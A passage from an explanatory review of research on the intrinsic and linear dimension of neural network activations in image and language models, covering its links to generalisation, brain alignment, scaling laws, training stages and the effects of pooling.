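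These values are far smaller than the number of units. In VGG-16, the 16-layer version of VGG, the first pooling layer has 802,816 units and the last hidden layer has 4,096. The estimate in VGG-16 kept rising after the number of units had started to fall, so wide early layers alone don't explain the rise. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so Ansuini and colleagues treat the larger estimates, including the peak values, as lower bounds.

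The profile also depends on the images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six VGG and ResNet networks on each of eleven image collections, seven of them medical. Each network learned from 1,750 examples to distinguish two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Konz and Mazurowski used the Levina-Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. The table gives the highest estimate in any layer and how far through the network it occurred, averaged over the six networks.

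| Images | Peak estimate | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 39 | 0.65 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26 | 0.77 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
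| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

The peak came at an average depth of 0.57 for the four non-medical collections and 0.35 for the medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical tasks rely on less abstract features, which a network can extract in earlier layers. The table supports this only weakly, because ImageNet peaks at the same depth as three of the medical collections, and without the prostate scans the medical average would also be 0.40.

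Across the eleven collections, the height of the peak correlated at 0.89 with the estimated dimension of the raw images and was roughly twice as large. This is odd if the estimates are accurate, because a layer that is a smooth function of the input should not have more dimensions than the input. The ImageNet peak of 39 is far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found, but the two studies used different estimators, tasks and amounts of training data, so the figures are not directly comparable.

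### Curvature, untrained networks and random labels

Ansuini and colleagues tested whether a low intrinsic dimension just means that the activations lie in a flat subspace with few directions. They counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, this count was about 200, while TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18. Like the participation ratio, the count is a measure of linear dimension.

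They then checked whether TwoNN was simply underestimating the dimension. They generated an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the real activations, and so the same linear dimension, but no curved structure. TwoNN's estimate for the artificial cloud was far higher and kept growing as they added points, while its estimate for the real activations hardly changed with the sample size. If the estimator were at fault, both estimates should have been similarly low, so the low value for the real activations reflects some structure that the covariances do not capture.

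Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on a curved manifold. That is plausible, but activations lying on many separate flat pieces, each oriented differently, would also have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension.

Comparing a VGG-16 before and after training suggests that the profile comes from training. With random weights, the estimate stayed nearly flat from the input to the last layer. Training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it at the end. The linear count followed much the same course across layers before and after training.

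The second control used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With the correct labels, the estimated dimension fell steadily from layer to layer. An initial rise appeared when the researchers gave each image a random brightness. They then shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise the training images. It did so perfectly, but the estimate grew in the second half of the network and almost reached the number of units in the output layer. Fitting the training data is therefore not enough to produce the decline in later layers. The decline seems to require labels that have some regular relation to the images, although this experiment involved only one small network.

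### Does a lower last-layer dimension go with better generalisation?

Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to generalise better, meaning they performed better on images that were not in their training data. They estimated this dimension from about 2,000 training images, this time drawn from all the ImageNet categories. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct category is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94 over all 14 networks and 0.99 within the ResNet family. If this relationship holds generally, you could predict which network will do best on new images from training images alone.

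However, the networks also differ in depth, width and design. Deeper ResNets make fewer errors, so anything that changes steadily with depth would correlate strongly with error across the five of them. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the dimension matters.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a link. In a second study, Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, start from a network that gets all $n$ training images right. If the activation vectors fill a $d$-dimensional region, the typical distance from a new vector to the nearest training vector shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. Suppose that neither the network's output nor the correct answer can change faster than some fixed rate as you move through this region. Then the loss $L$ on new images, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, is limited by that distance:

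$$L \le C\,n^{-1/d}$$

Halving this limit requires $2^d$ times as many images, which is 4,096 times as many when $d$ is 12 and about 34 million times when $d$ is 25. Because this is only an upper limit and the constant $C$ can differ between networks, a network with a higher last-layer dimension can still have a lower loss.

A test of this idea used the same eleven collections and six networks, with training sets of 500 to 1,750 images. Test loss generally rose with the last-layer dimension. But this comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and a hard task might raise both the loss and the dimension.

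Their results for the raw images show how much the dimension can leave out. Loss also rose with the dimension of the images themselves, but much more steeply for medical images. For a similar dimension and the same number of training examples, networks trained on medical images tended to do much worse. Konz and Mazurowski attribute part of this gap to label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels:

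$$K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert}$$

Here $x_j$ is an image and $y_j$ is its label, 0 or 1. Label sharpness was typically about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for medical images and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the others. This difference makes sense because a small tumour can change a scan's label while leaving most of the image the same. Including label sharpness in the formula made it fit the losses better for all six architectures, but other differences could also contribute.

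Varying how one network is trained is a more direct test than comparing many networks. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues trained ResNet-18 many times on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, varying the amount of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They regularised with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Every network classified all its training images correctly.

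Stronger regularisation lowered the last-layer dimension, and lower values generally went with higher accuracy on held-out images. With too much regularisation, however, accuracy got worse while the last-layer dimension kept falling, and the peak dimension in the early layers dropped rapidly. Brown and colleagues suggest that excessive regularisation stops the early layers from extracting enough varied features. In their experiments, the most accurate networks tended to have a high peak and a low last-layer dimension. A low last-layer dimension alone doesn't show whether a network has discarded only irrelevant information or useful information too.

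The same paper also reports on small transformers, a different type of network, trained on division in modular arithmetic. Such networks can memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. When this happened, the last-layer dimension dropped sharply. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in networks that grokked and 16.16 in those that did not. The networks also differed in weight decay and in the amount of training data, either of which could explain the gap. The timing of the drop within each run is better evidence of a link between dimension and grokking.

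### Networks that learn without labels

The studies above all concern networks trained on labelled examples. Mordacq and colleagues tested 33 image models, most of them trained on images alone or on images paired with text. They applied the spanning-tree estimator to the activations that a classifier would receive. They measured each model's quality by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its activations.

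Models with a lower dimension were generally more accurate. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.74, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as dimension rose. The dimension measured on ImageNet also helped predict how well the models did on other image collections. Models trained on images and text fitted the pattern least well. Since the 33 models range from about 20 million to 7 billion parameters, size might explain part of the correlation.

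Their next experiment largely avoids this problem. They trained the same architecture with different settings and chose the version with the lowest dimension, without looking at any labels. The results for three training methods, with all the settings pooled, were:

| Training method | Range of accuracies | Accuracy of the version with the lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% |
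| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% |

The rule avoided the worst versions, and its choice for I-JEPA was close to the best. It was less useful for choosing between fairly good versions. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and the rule picked a version at 62.3%.

### Agreement between models and with the brain

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether dimension also predicts how similar models are to each other. They studied many versions of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, using photographs that people had viewed in a brain scanner. For each pair of models, they reduced both sets of activations to 300 directions and fitted a linear formula to predict one set from the other. The alignment score was the share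 of variance that the formula explained on held-out images. They predicted brain activity from each model in the same way.

Models with a lower intrinsic dimension, as measured by the Levina-Bickel estimator with 100 neighbours, were more similar to the most accurate model, better predicted activity in a body-selective visual area, and had higher ImageNet accuracy. Dimension correlated most strongly with these three outcomes overall when the estimator used small neighbourhoods. With larger neighbourhoods, the correlations weakened and some changed sign.

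Yu and colleagues conclude that local structure matters more than global structure, but the evidence for this is less clear for the brain than for accuracy. When they extended the analysis to 51 models from four families, they used the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each outcome, which favours strong correlations. For brain activity this was 1,000 neighbours, which is not especially local, compared with 50 for accuracy and similarity between models. They also describe the correlation between dimension and brain alignment as negative in the main text but as positive in every subject in an appendix. This may be a wording mistake, but it concerns the direction of a main result.

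### Why higher linear dimension can also be better

Other evidence, however, seems to favor a higher dimension. In 2024 Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, compared many image networks as models of the visual cortex. They used each network's activations to predict responses to new images in recordings from monkeys' brain cells and in human brain scans. Networks with a higher dimension tended to make better predictions, and they were also better at learning new categories.

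Elmoznino and Bonner measured dimension with the participation ratio, so their finding is about linear dimension. The arrow example from the start of the article shows how a high linear dimension can help while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. On the flat circle, a weighted sum of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ is always a single broad wave, so it cannot pick out a narrow range of angles. On the curve whose coordinates run up to $\cos 50\theta$ and $\sin 50\theta$, a weighted sum can peak sharply at any angle, so a linear formula can extract much more from the layer. Elmoznino and Bonner predicted brain activity with linear formulas, so we would expect them to find such an advantage.

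Mordacq and colleagues observed the two kinds of dimension moving in opposite directions within one model. As they trained a small vision transformer with DINO, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank rose. The effective rank is another soft count of straight directions. It is defined as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value of the table of activations divided by the sum of all the singular values. Over the full set of models, higher effective rank went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Part of this may come from layer width, because a wider layer can have a higher effective rank. Width can't explain the DINO result, since the architecture stayed the same throughout.

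Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing intrinsic with linear dimension, which is a separate issue from the size of the neighbourhood. The measure Yu and colleagues call global is the Levina-Bickel estimate with many neighbours, not the participation ratio, so their results don't contradict Elmoznino and Bonner's. Yu and colleagues also reduced every model to 300 directions before predicting brain activity, so a model with a linear dimension above 300 could not make full use of it. To settle the question for the visual cortex, researchers would need to measure both kinds of dimension in the same models and use the same method to predict brain activity.

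### Last-layer dimension and the benefit of larger networks

As networks get larger, their loss often falls as a power of the number of parameters $P$, the adjustable numbers in the network:

$$L(P) \propto P^{-\alpha}$$

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that the last-layer dimension $d$ determines the exponent, and that $\alpha$ is about $4/d$. Their argument treats the network as a way of approximating a smooth function over a $d$-dimensional region:

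1. Divide the region into small cubes with sides of length $s$. The number of cubes is about $s^{-d}$. If each parameter pays for roughly one cube, then $P = s^{-d}$, so $s = P^{-1/d}$.
2. In each cube, approximate the function with a linear one. This is a reasonable model of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, because such networks compute functions made of linear pieces. What the linear approximation misses is the function's curvature, so the error is proportional to $s^2$.
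3. If the loss is the squared error, it is proportional to $s^4$, which equals $P^{-4/d}$. The usual loss for classification also grows with the square of small errors, so it has the same exponent.

Halving the loss would take four times as many parameters if the dimension were 8, and 32 times as many if it were 20.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on artificial tasks. They created random "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 input values, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They measured $\alpha$ from how the students' loss fell with size, and $d$ from 12,000 activation vectors in a student's last hidden layer. The two measurements were independent, and $4/\alpha$ was close to $d$ throughout. The theory also predicts that the exponent becomes $2p/d$ if you replace the squared error with the error raised to the power $p$. This matched their results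 for a teacher of dimension about 7.

The relation $\alpha = 4/d$ can fail when a task splits into parts. Sharma and Kaplan trained students on the sum of two teachers' outputs, where one teacher had three inputs and the other had six. The students' last-layer dimension was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but their loss fell about as fast as it would have for the six-input teacher alone. A student can learn the two functions separately, so only the harder one limits its progress. Sharma and Kaplan therefore expect $\alpha$ to be at least $4/d$, and equal to it only when the task has no such simple structure.

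The prediction fitted well for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. On three other image collections, the loss followed a power law less clearly. The prediction was further off for a GPT-2 language model, where the known exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but the estimate was above 90. This is consistent with the inequality, but it shows that the measured dimension may be a poor guide to the actual exponent.

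The theory also assumes that networks of different sizes have the same last-layer dimension. In the student networks, it rose by only about 10% from the smallest to the largest. But Yu and colleagues found that larger ConvNeXt models had a lower local dimension, with a correlation of −0.756 between dimension and the logarithm of parameter count. If the dimension changes with size, you can't predict the benefit of a larger network from the dimension measured in just one network.

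### Hyperparameters can affect both dimension and error

Research on a related measure, the dimension of the path that a network's weights take during training, shows that these correlations can mislead. Birdal and colleagues had linked this dimension to the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's errors on training data and on new data. In 2024 Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues tested the link in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* and found that hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, confounded the correlation. The dimension also failed to predict generalisation in networks that started from poor initial weights.

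For example, the learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Changing it can alter both the shape of the path and the generalisation gap. If you pool runs with different learning rates, the dimension and the gap may be correlated even if they are unrelated among runs with the same learning rate.

Tan and colleagues studied weights, so their results don't directly apply to activations. But the same problem can arise when researchers compare models of different sizes. One way to check is the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two quantities would be related if a third stayed fixed. For dimension $x$, accuracy $y$ and model size $z$, it is

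$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the ConvNeXt models, size correlated with dimension at −0.756 and with accuracy at 0.949. Size alone could therefore produce a correlation between dimension and accuracy of about −0.72, the product of the two. Lower dimension would add information about accuracy beyond what size provides only if the observed correlation were stronger than that.

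Ansuini and colleagues came closest to removing such influences by training the same VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in 50 runs that differed only in the random initial weights. Across these runs, the correlation between last-layer dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They point out that accuracy barely varied between the runs, so there was little variation to predict, and they attribute the differences in accuracy among their original 14 networks mostly to architecture.

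## What has been found in language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, whose layers each compute an activation vector for every token, using information from the tokens before it. Some researchers pick one token per passage and others average over all the tokens, which may explain some of their disagreements.

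### A peak in the middle layers

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has about 7 or 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer. The researchers took 20-token passages from three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, which mixes web pages, code, books and papers. They split the passages from each collection into five sets of 10,000.

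For each passage, the researchers saved the last token's activation vector at every layer. In these models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole passage. They estimated the intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, using a neighbour number $k$ from the range where the estimate was stable, usually around 32.

The estimates were in the tens. In four of the models, a peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, which was as high as the first in OLMo and smaller in the others. The results changed little when the researchers halved or doubled $k$, or when they tried passages of 128 tokens with Pythia and OPT. Larger versions of Pythia had higher peaks, but the peak did not grow in proportion to the number of units.

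These figures describe how the points spread out over a range of distances. They are not dimensions in the strict sense, because there are only finitely many 20-token passages.

The peak comes from training, since the untrained Pythia network had none. Across copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, the estimate grew at every layer and the peak became sharper. Training therefore raised the dimension of the last layers in Pythia but lowered it in the VGG-16 image classifier.

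### Shuffled text lowers the estimate

Cheng and colleagues found that random text has a lower intrinsic dimension than real text, even though any word in it can follow any other. They made the random text by shuffling the tokens of each collection and cutting the result into new 20-token passages, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed the grammar and meaning. The estimate for these passages stayed low in every layer.

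The researchers often used a different $k$ for the two kinds of text, which weakens this comparison. For Llama on the novels, $k$ was 32 for real text and 128 for shuffled text. But for OPT and Pythia on the novels, $k$ was the same for both and the peak was still clearly higher for real text, so the choice of $k$ can't fully explain the difference.

The low estimate here came from text with almost no structure, so a low value alone does not show that a network has found the structure in its data. A layer's dimension can be low because the network has discarded irrelevant variation, or because it computes very little from the input. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with shuffled inputs or an untrained network, or a direct test of what information the layer contains.

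### Why Cheng and colleagues call the peak a phase of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues used such direct tests. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small network that predicts some property of a sentence from the layer's activation vectors. If the probe is accurate, the layer contains information about that property.

Two of the properties, sentence length and which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, were superficial. Probes for sentence length began to do much worse at or shortly before the start of the peak. Probes for individual words got worse after the first few layers. They tended to improve again after the peak, probably because the model has to predict a specific next word.

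In three other tests, which depended on grammar or meaning, the probe had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, replaced a noun or verb with a random one, or reversed the order of two clauses. Accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of simple classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there. In OPT, where the peak comes late, accuracy on the grammar and meaning tests levelled off late as well. This suggests that the peak and the levelling off are connected, and don't just both happen to occur at a certain depth.

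The researchers also compared layers by their neighbours, using a measure called information imbalance. For each passage, find its nearest neighbour in layer $A$, then look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer $B$. With $N$ passages and $r_{ij}$ as the rank of passage $j$ among the neighbours of passage $i$, the measure is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j \,:\, r^A_{ij} = 1} r^B_{ij}$$

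The value is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also very near each other in $B$, and close to 1 if $A$ doesn't help predict which points are near each other in $B$. For example, if a point's nearest neighbour in $A$ is on average its 500th nearest of 10,000 in $B$, the value is 0.1. Cheng and colleagues used this value as their threshold for a close match.

Passages that were nearest neighbours in layers around the peak were often far apart in the model's first layer, so they were no longer grouped by their surface form. Yet the peak layers of different models matched each other closely. When one model had a much higher peak, the match was stronger in one direction. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest estimates, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the other way around. Some layers outside the peaks also matched, so layers of different models can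 match without having a high dimension.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from these results that the peak marks a phase in which the model first builds an abstract description of the text. The timing supports this, but it doesn't show that the high dimension makes the abstraction possible. Probe accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak while the dimension fell, so later layers keep the same information with fewer dimensions. The researchers say that establishing a causal link would require experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

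They also tested whether the peak is related to how well a model predicts text, measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, an earlier peak went with lower surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.65 between surprisal and the layer where the peak starts). A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant. The 15 points come from only five models, so even the first result is based on fewer than 15 independent cases.

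### Is the meaning in the peak or in the valley?

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, located meaning in a different place. It mainly examined transformers trained on proteins and images. Proteins are chains of about 20 kinds of amino acid, so a model can process them much like text. The image models, iGPT, process a picture as a sequence of coloured pixels and predict the next one. The researchers averaged the activation vectors over all tokens in a sequence and estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN.

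| Model | Parameters | Peak estimate | Estimate after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | 35 million | 20 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT (images) | 76 million | 25 | 22 |
| iGPT | 455 million | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 |

The peak grew with the size of the model, but the low value after it did not. For proteins, this low value is close to the 6 to 12 dimensions that an earlier study estimated by comparing the sequences without a neural network. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that the layers after the peak reflect how much the proteins vary as a result of evolution. In the last layers of the protein models, the dimension rose again towards its value at the input, which makes sense because their task is to fill in missing parts of the input.

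To find which layers held the meaningful information, Valeriani and colleagues counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours shared its class. The classes were ImageNet categories for images and, for proteins, groups of distant evolutionary relatives whose sequences can be quite different. The share of neighbours in the same class increased as the dimension fell and was highest in the valley after the peak. The researchers therefore propose choosing the best layer for other tasks by finding the valley, which requires no labels. During training, the peak appeared first and the valley deepened later.

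Cheng and colleagues point out that the two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged tokens, and they also tested for meaning with nearest neighbours, a stricter test than a probe. A probe can find information anywhere in the activation vector, even if it has little effect on the distances between points, whereas neighbours share a class only if the class has a large effect on those distances. Suppose a layer encodes a passage's subject along with 30 other equally important variables. A probe could find the subject easily, but two neighbouring passages might have different subjects. If later layers shrink the other variables, the dimension falls and neighbouring passages start to share a subject, although the later layers contain no new information.

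On this reading, both studies could be right if the models work out the meaning during the peak and remove other variation afterwards. But the studies also used different kinds of data and models, and researchers would need to run both tests on the same activations to separate these influences.

A falling dimension near the output can reflect the model settling on an answer. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports GRIDE estimates for six Llama and Mistral models answering multiple-choice questions by letter. The researchers varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and tested versions with extra training on the task. The dimension profiles were similar in the early layers and diverged from the middle onwards. In the last layers, the dimension was lower when the points formed clusters that matched the answer letters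 better. The paper attributes this to the model needing fewer features once it has started to encode the letter. The estimates used only 16 neighbours, so they describe variation within each cluster rather than the choice between letters if the clusters are large and well separated.

### Layers with a higher dimension predict brain activity better

Researchers have long been able to predict a person's brain activity while they listen to a story from a language model's activations for the same words, and the middle layers usually work best. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* tests whether the middle layers' advantage is related to the peak in dimension. It covers six versions of OPT and Pythia and three speech models. The brain data came from scans of three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts, and from electrodes on the brains of nine others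 who heard a single 30-minute podcast.

In the language models, the layers with the highest dimension were also the best at predicting brain activity, or close to the best. The rank correlation between dimension and prediction quality across all their layers was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes, compared with only 0.40 and 0.29 for the speech models. The last layer of the language models was always the best at predicting the next word, but the best layer for predicting brain activity was 40 to 70% of the way through. This didn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that layers predict brain activity well because they are good at predicting the next word.

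Correlations across layers are easy to get, however, because any two quantities that rise and then fall over the layers will correlate. Two further experiments address this problem. In the first, the researchers followed Pythia through training and found that dimension and brain prediction grew together, with a correlation of 0.96 for the scans. This is more convincing, although many other things also change during training. In the second, they trained one layer of a speech model to predict the brain scans directly, and both the layer's dimension and the amount of information about meaning in it increased.

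They then tested whether a high dimension is enough to predict brain activity well. They gave each word a random vector and passed it through fixed random functions, producing high-dimensional features with no learned information about language. Even with an estimated dimension above 150, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of trained models with a lower dimension reached more than 0.1. The researchers conclude that the high dimension is a symptom of rich features, not the reason for good predictions. So a high dimension, like a low one, does not prove that a model has learned something useful.

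Another study found that the link can weaken later in training. *Triple Phase Transitions* follows several models of about 7 billion parameters and compares them with scans of six people watching films and television series. It identifies three stages:

1. After about 1 to 10 billion tokens of training, the models began to follow the instructions in test questions, and brain prediction improved suddenly.
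2. From about 10 to 300 billion tokens, test scores stagnated and brain prediction got worse.
3. After about 300 billion tokens, test scores rose sharply and brain prediction recovered slightly.

In OLMo 2, the GRIDE estimate closely followed how well the model predicted brain activity through the first two stages but not the third. This is hard to reconcile with Pythia, where the dimension kept growing over a training run of only about 300 billion tokens. The studies differ in several ways that could matter. *Triple Phase Transitions* uses a late layer, averages over tokens, and records units inside the layer's feed-forward block instead of the layer's output. Its texts are short descriptions of film scenes, which are less varied than the Pile.

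### The correlation dimension of a model's predictions

The work described so far uses nearest-neighbour estimators on passages from many texts. Xin Du and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii instead applied the Grassberger-Procaccia method to a single text. They treat the text as the path of a system that changes over time, much as physicists treat chaotic systems. Each point on the path is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to every token in the vocabulary at one position in the text. Two points are close if the model assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities at both positions.

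Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, measured the distance between predictions $p_t$ and $p_s$ with the Fisher-Rao distance, a standard way to compare probability distributions:

$$d(p_t, p_s) = 2 \arccos \sum_w \sqrt{p_t(w)\, p_s(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ and equals 1 if the predictions are identical, which makes the distance 0. In a second paper, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) took the logarithm of every probability and used ordinary straight-line distance. Taking logarithms gives much more weight to differences in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The average estimates were as follows.

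| Text | Distance | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| English books | Fisher-Rao | 6.4 |
| German books | Fisher-Rao | 5.8 |
| Chinese books | Fisher-Rao | 6.8 |
| Japanese books | Fisher-Rao | 7.3 |
| English books, shuffled | Fisher-Rao | 13.0 |
| English books, model with random weights | Fisher-Rao | about 80 |
| English philosophy articles | log-probabilities | about 6.5 |
| C, Java and Python code | log-probabilities | about 5 |
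| A short pattern, repeated | log-probabilities | 1.8 |

A dimension of 6.5 means that if you halve the distance within which you treat two predictions as the same, you can tell apart about 90 times as many contexts, since $2^{6.5}$ is about 90.

Estimates for English prose average 6.5 but vary widely. Among the 60 philosophy articles, estimates from one Qwen model ranged from 3.3 for an article on the prisoner's dilemma to 8.3 for one on ontological commitment. The difference between prose and code is also smaller than it looks, because the model could see all the earlier text when the estimates for code were made, which tends to lower the result. Under the same condition, English books averaged 6.1 and Spanish books 5.4.

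The Fisher-Rao figures also depend on which positions are included. In the 2024 study, Du and Tanaka-Ishii left out every position where the model gave one token a probability of 0.5 or more. When they kept these positions for *Don Quixote*, the slope at small distances fell below 2. They argue that such positions only reflect the behaviour of single words, while the rest show how the text develops. That may be a good reason to exclude them, but the figure of 6.4 then applies only to the model's uncertain predictions.

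Shuffling doubled the estimate here but lowered it in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The results are compatible because this experiment measured predictions along a single text, while Cheng and colleagues measured hidden layers over thousands of separate passages. Whether random text has a high or low dimension therefore depends on what is measured. Even the correlation dimension doesn't always rise with disorder. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write deliberately incoherent passages, the passages averaged 4.0, compared with 5.0 for its normal writing.

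### From the last hidden layer to the predictions

Although this method uses the model's output, the output has a simple relation to the last hidden layer. Let $h_t$ be that layer's activation vector at position $t$, after the model has normalised it. The model multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token, then converts the results into probabilities. The vector of log-probabilities is

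$$x_t = W h_t - \log\Big(\sum_w e^{(W h_t)_w}\Big)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. So $x_t$ may have 50,000 or more coordinates, but it depends only on the few thousand in $h_t$.

This function is a Lipschitz map, so it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor $L$. Any two activation vectors closer than $r$ give predictions closer than $Lr$. As $r$ decreases, the share of close pairs therefore can't shrink faster for the predictions than for the activation vectors, so the predictions can't have a higher correlation dimension than the activation vectors.

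Normally the dimension can't go down either. The second term subtracts the same number from every coordinate of $x_t$, so you can remove it by subtracting the average of the coordinates from each one. This leaves tens of thousands of linear equations in only a few thousand unknowns, the coordinates of $h_t$. If these equations determine $h_t$ uniquely, another Lipschitz map recovers the activation vector from the log-probabilities, so the two clouds have the same dimension.

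However, this equality holds only in the limit of very small distances. At the distances researchers can measure, the estimate can change because $W$ stretches some directions far more than others. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found a similar effect when they summed the log-probabilities in groups to reduce the number of coordinates and save computing time. In theory, a typical linear reduction like this preserves a dimension of about 6 as long as at least that many coordinates remain. For one article, the estimate was 5.92 with all 151,643 coordinates and 5.81 with 10,000, but it rose to 6.77 with 300.

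You also can't compare 6.5 directly with the estimates for hidden layers. The points behind 6.5 come from one text, which probably covers only a small part of what the model can represent. Many of them come from nearby positions in it, while Cheng and colleagues used separate passages.

### Context length and the stages of training

Du and Tanaka-Ishii then limited how many earlier tokens the model could see. With a single token, the correlation dimension of the philosophy articles was about 3. It rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, then fell slowly to about 6.5 with longer contexts. They suggest that a little context reveals more variety in the text, and that a longer context lets the model identify some of it as redundant. They did not test this explanation separately. The dimension also passes through 6.5 as it rises from 3 to 8, with far fewer than 32 tokens of context, so the same value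 can have different causes.

A similar rise and fall occurred during training in the larger Pythia models. The dimension first dropped quickly as the models learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then rose as they began to use longer contexts, and finally declined gradually. The models got steadily better at predicting the next token throughout, so the usual measure of progress would not have revealed these stages.

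These three stages differ from those in *Triple Phase Transitions*, where the dimension rose and then fell, and from what Cheng and colleagues saw in Pythia's hidden layers, where the dimension grew throughout training. This may be partly because an untrained model's predictions are close to random, which gives them a very high correlation dimension, while its hidden layers start with a low one.

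The two smallest Pythia models, with 14 million and 160 million parameters, did not follow this pattern. Late in training their correlation dimension rose suddenly to about 8, and at the same time they got worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from earlier in the prompt.

In another test, Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked seven models to continue a long list of little-known scholars from one of the philosophy articles. The two models with the highest correlation dimension on this article, 6.7 and 8.5, recalled several of the real names. The other five scored between 3.1 and 4.4 and mostly invented names, although the best of them got two right. This is only one article, but here the models with a low dimension had learned less about the text.

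## How does pooling change the estimate?

Researchers' results disagree partly because they turn activations into points in different ways. Many of these choices involve pooling, or combining several things into one. Pooling the positions in an image or the tokens in a text changes the activation vectors themselves. Pooling inputs from different classes changes which vectors are in the cloud of points, and pooling estimates from different parts of the cloud changes only the final calculation.

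### Positions in an image

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map, which has one grid of activations, called a channel, for each filter. You can flatten the feature map into one activation vector, or average each channel over all positions to get one number per channel.

Suppose a set of images shows an object that varies in horizontal position, vertical position and one aspect of its shape. If the feature map reflects all three, its cloud has dimension 3. When the object moves, the pattern of activations moves with it, but each channel's average stays the same, apart from small effects at the edges. Only the shape affects the averages, so their cloud has dimension 1. The averages are therefore useful for studying which features the layer detects, but they give too low a count of everything the layer keeps.

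Averaging over positions is a Lipschitz map, so it can't raise the true dimension. It also limits the dimension to the number of channels. In VGG-16's first pooling layer, averaging would reduce 802,816 units to 64 numbers, one for each channel.

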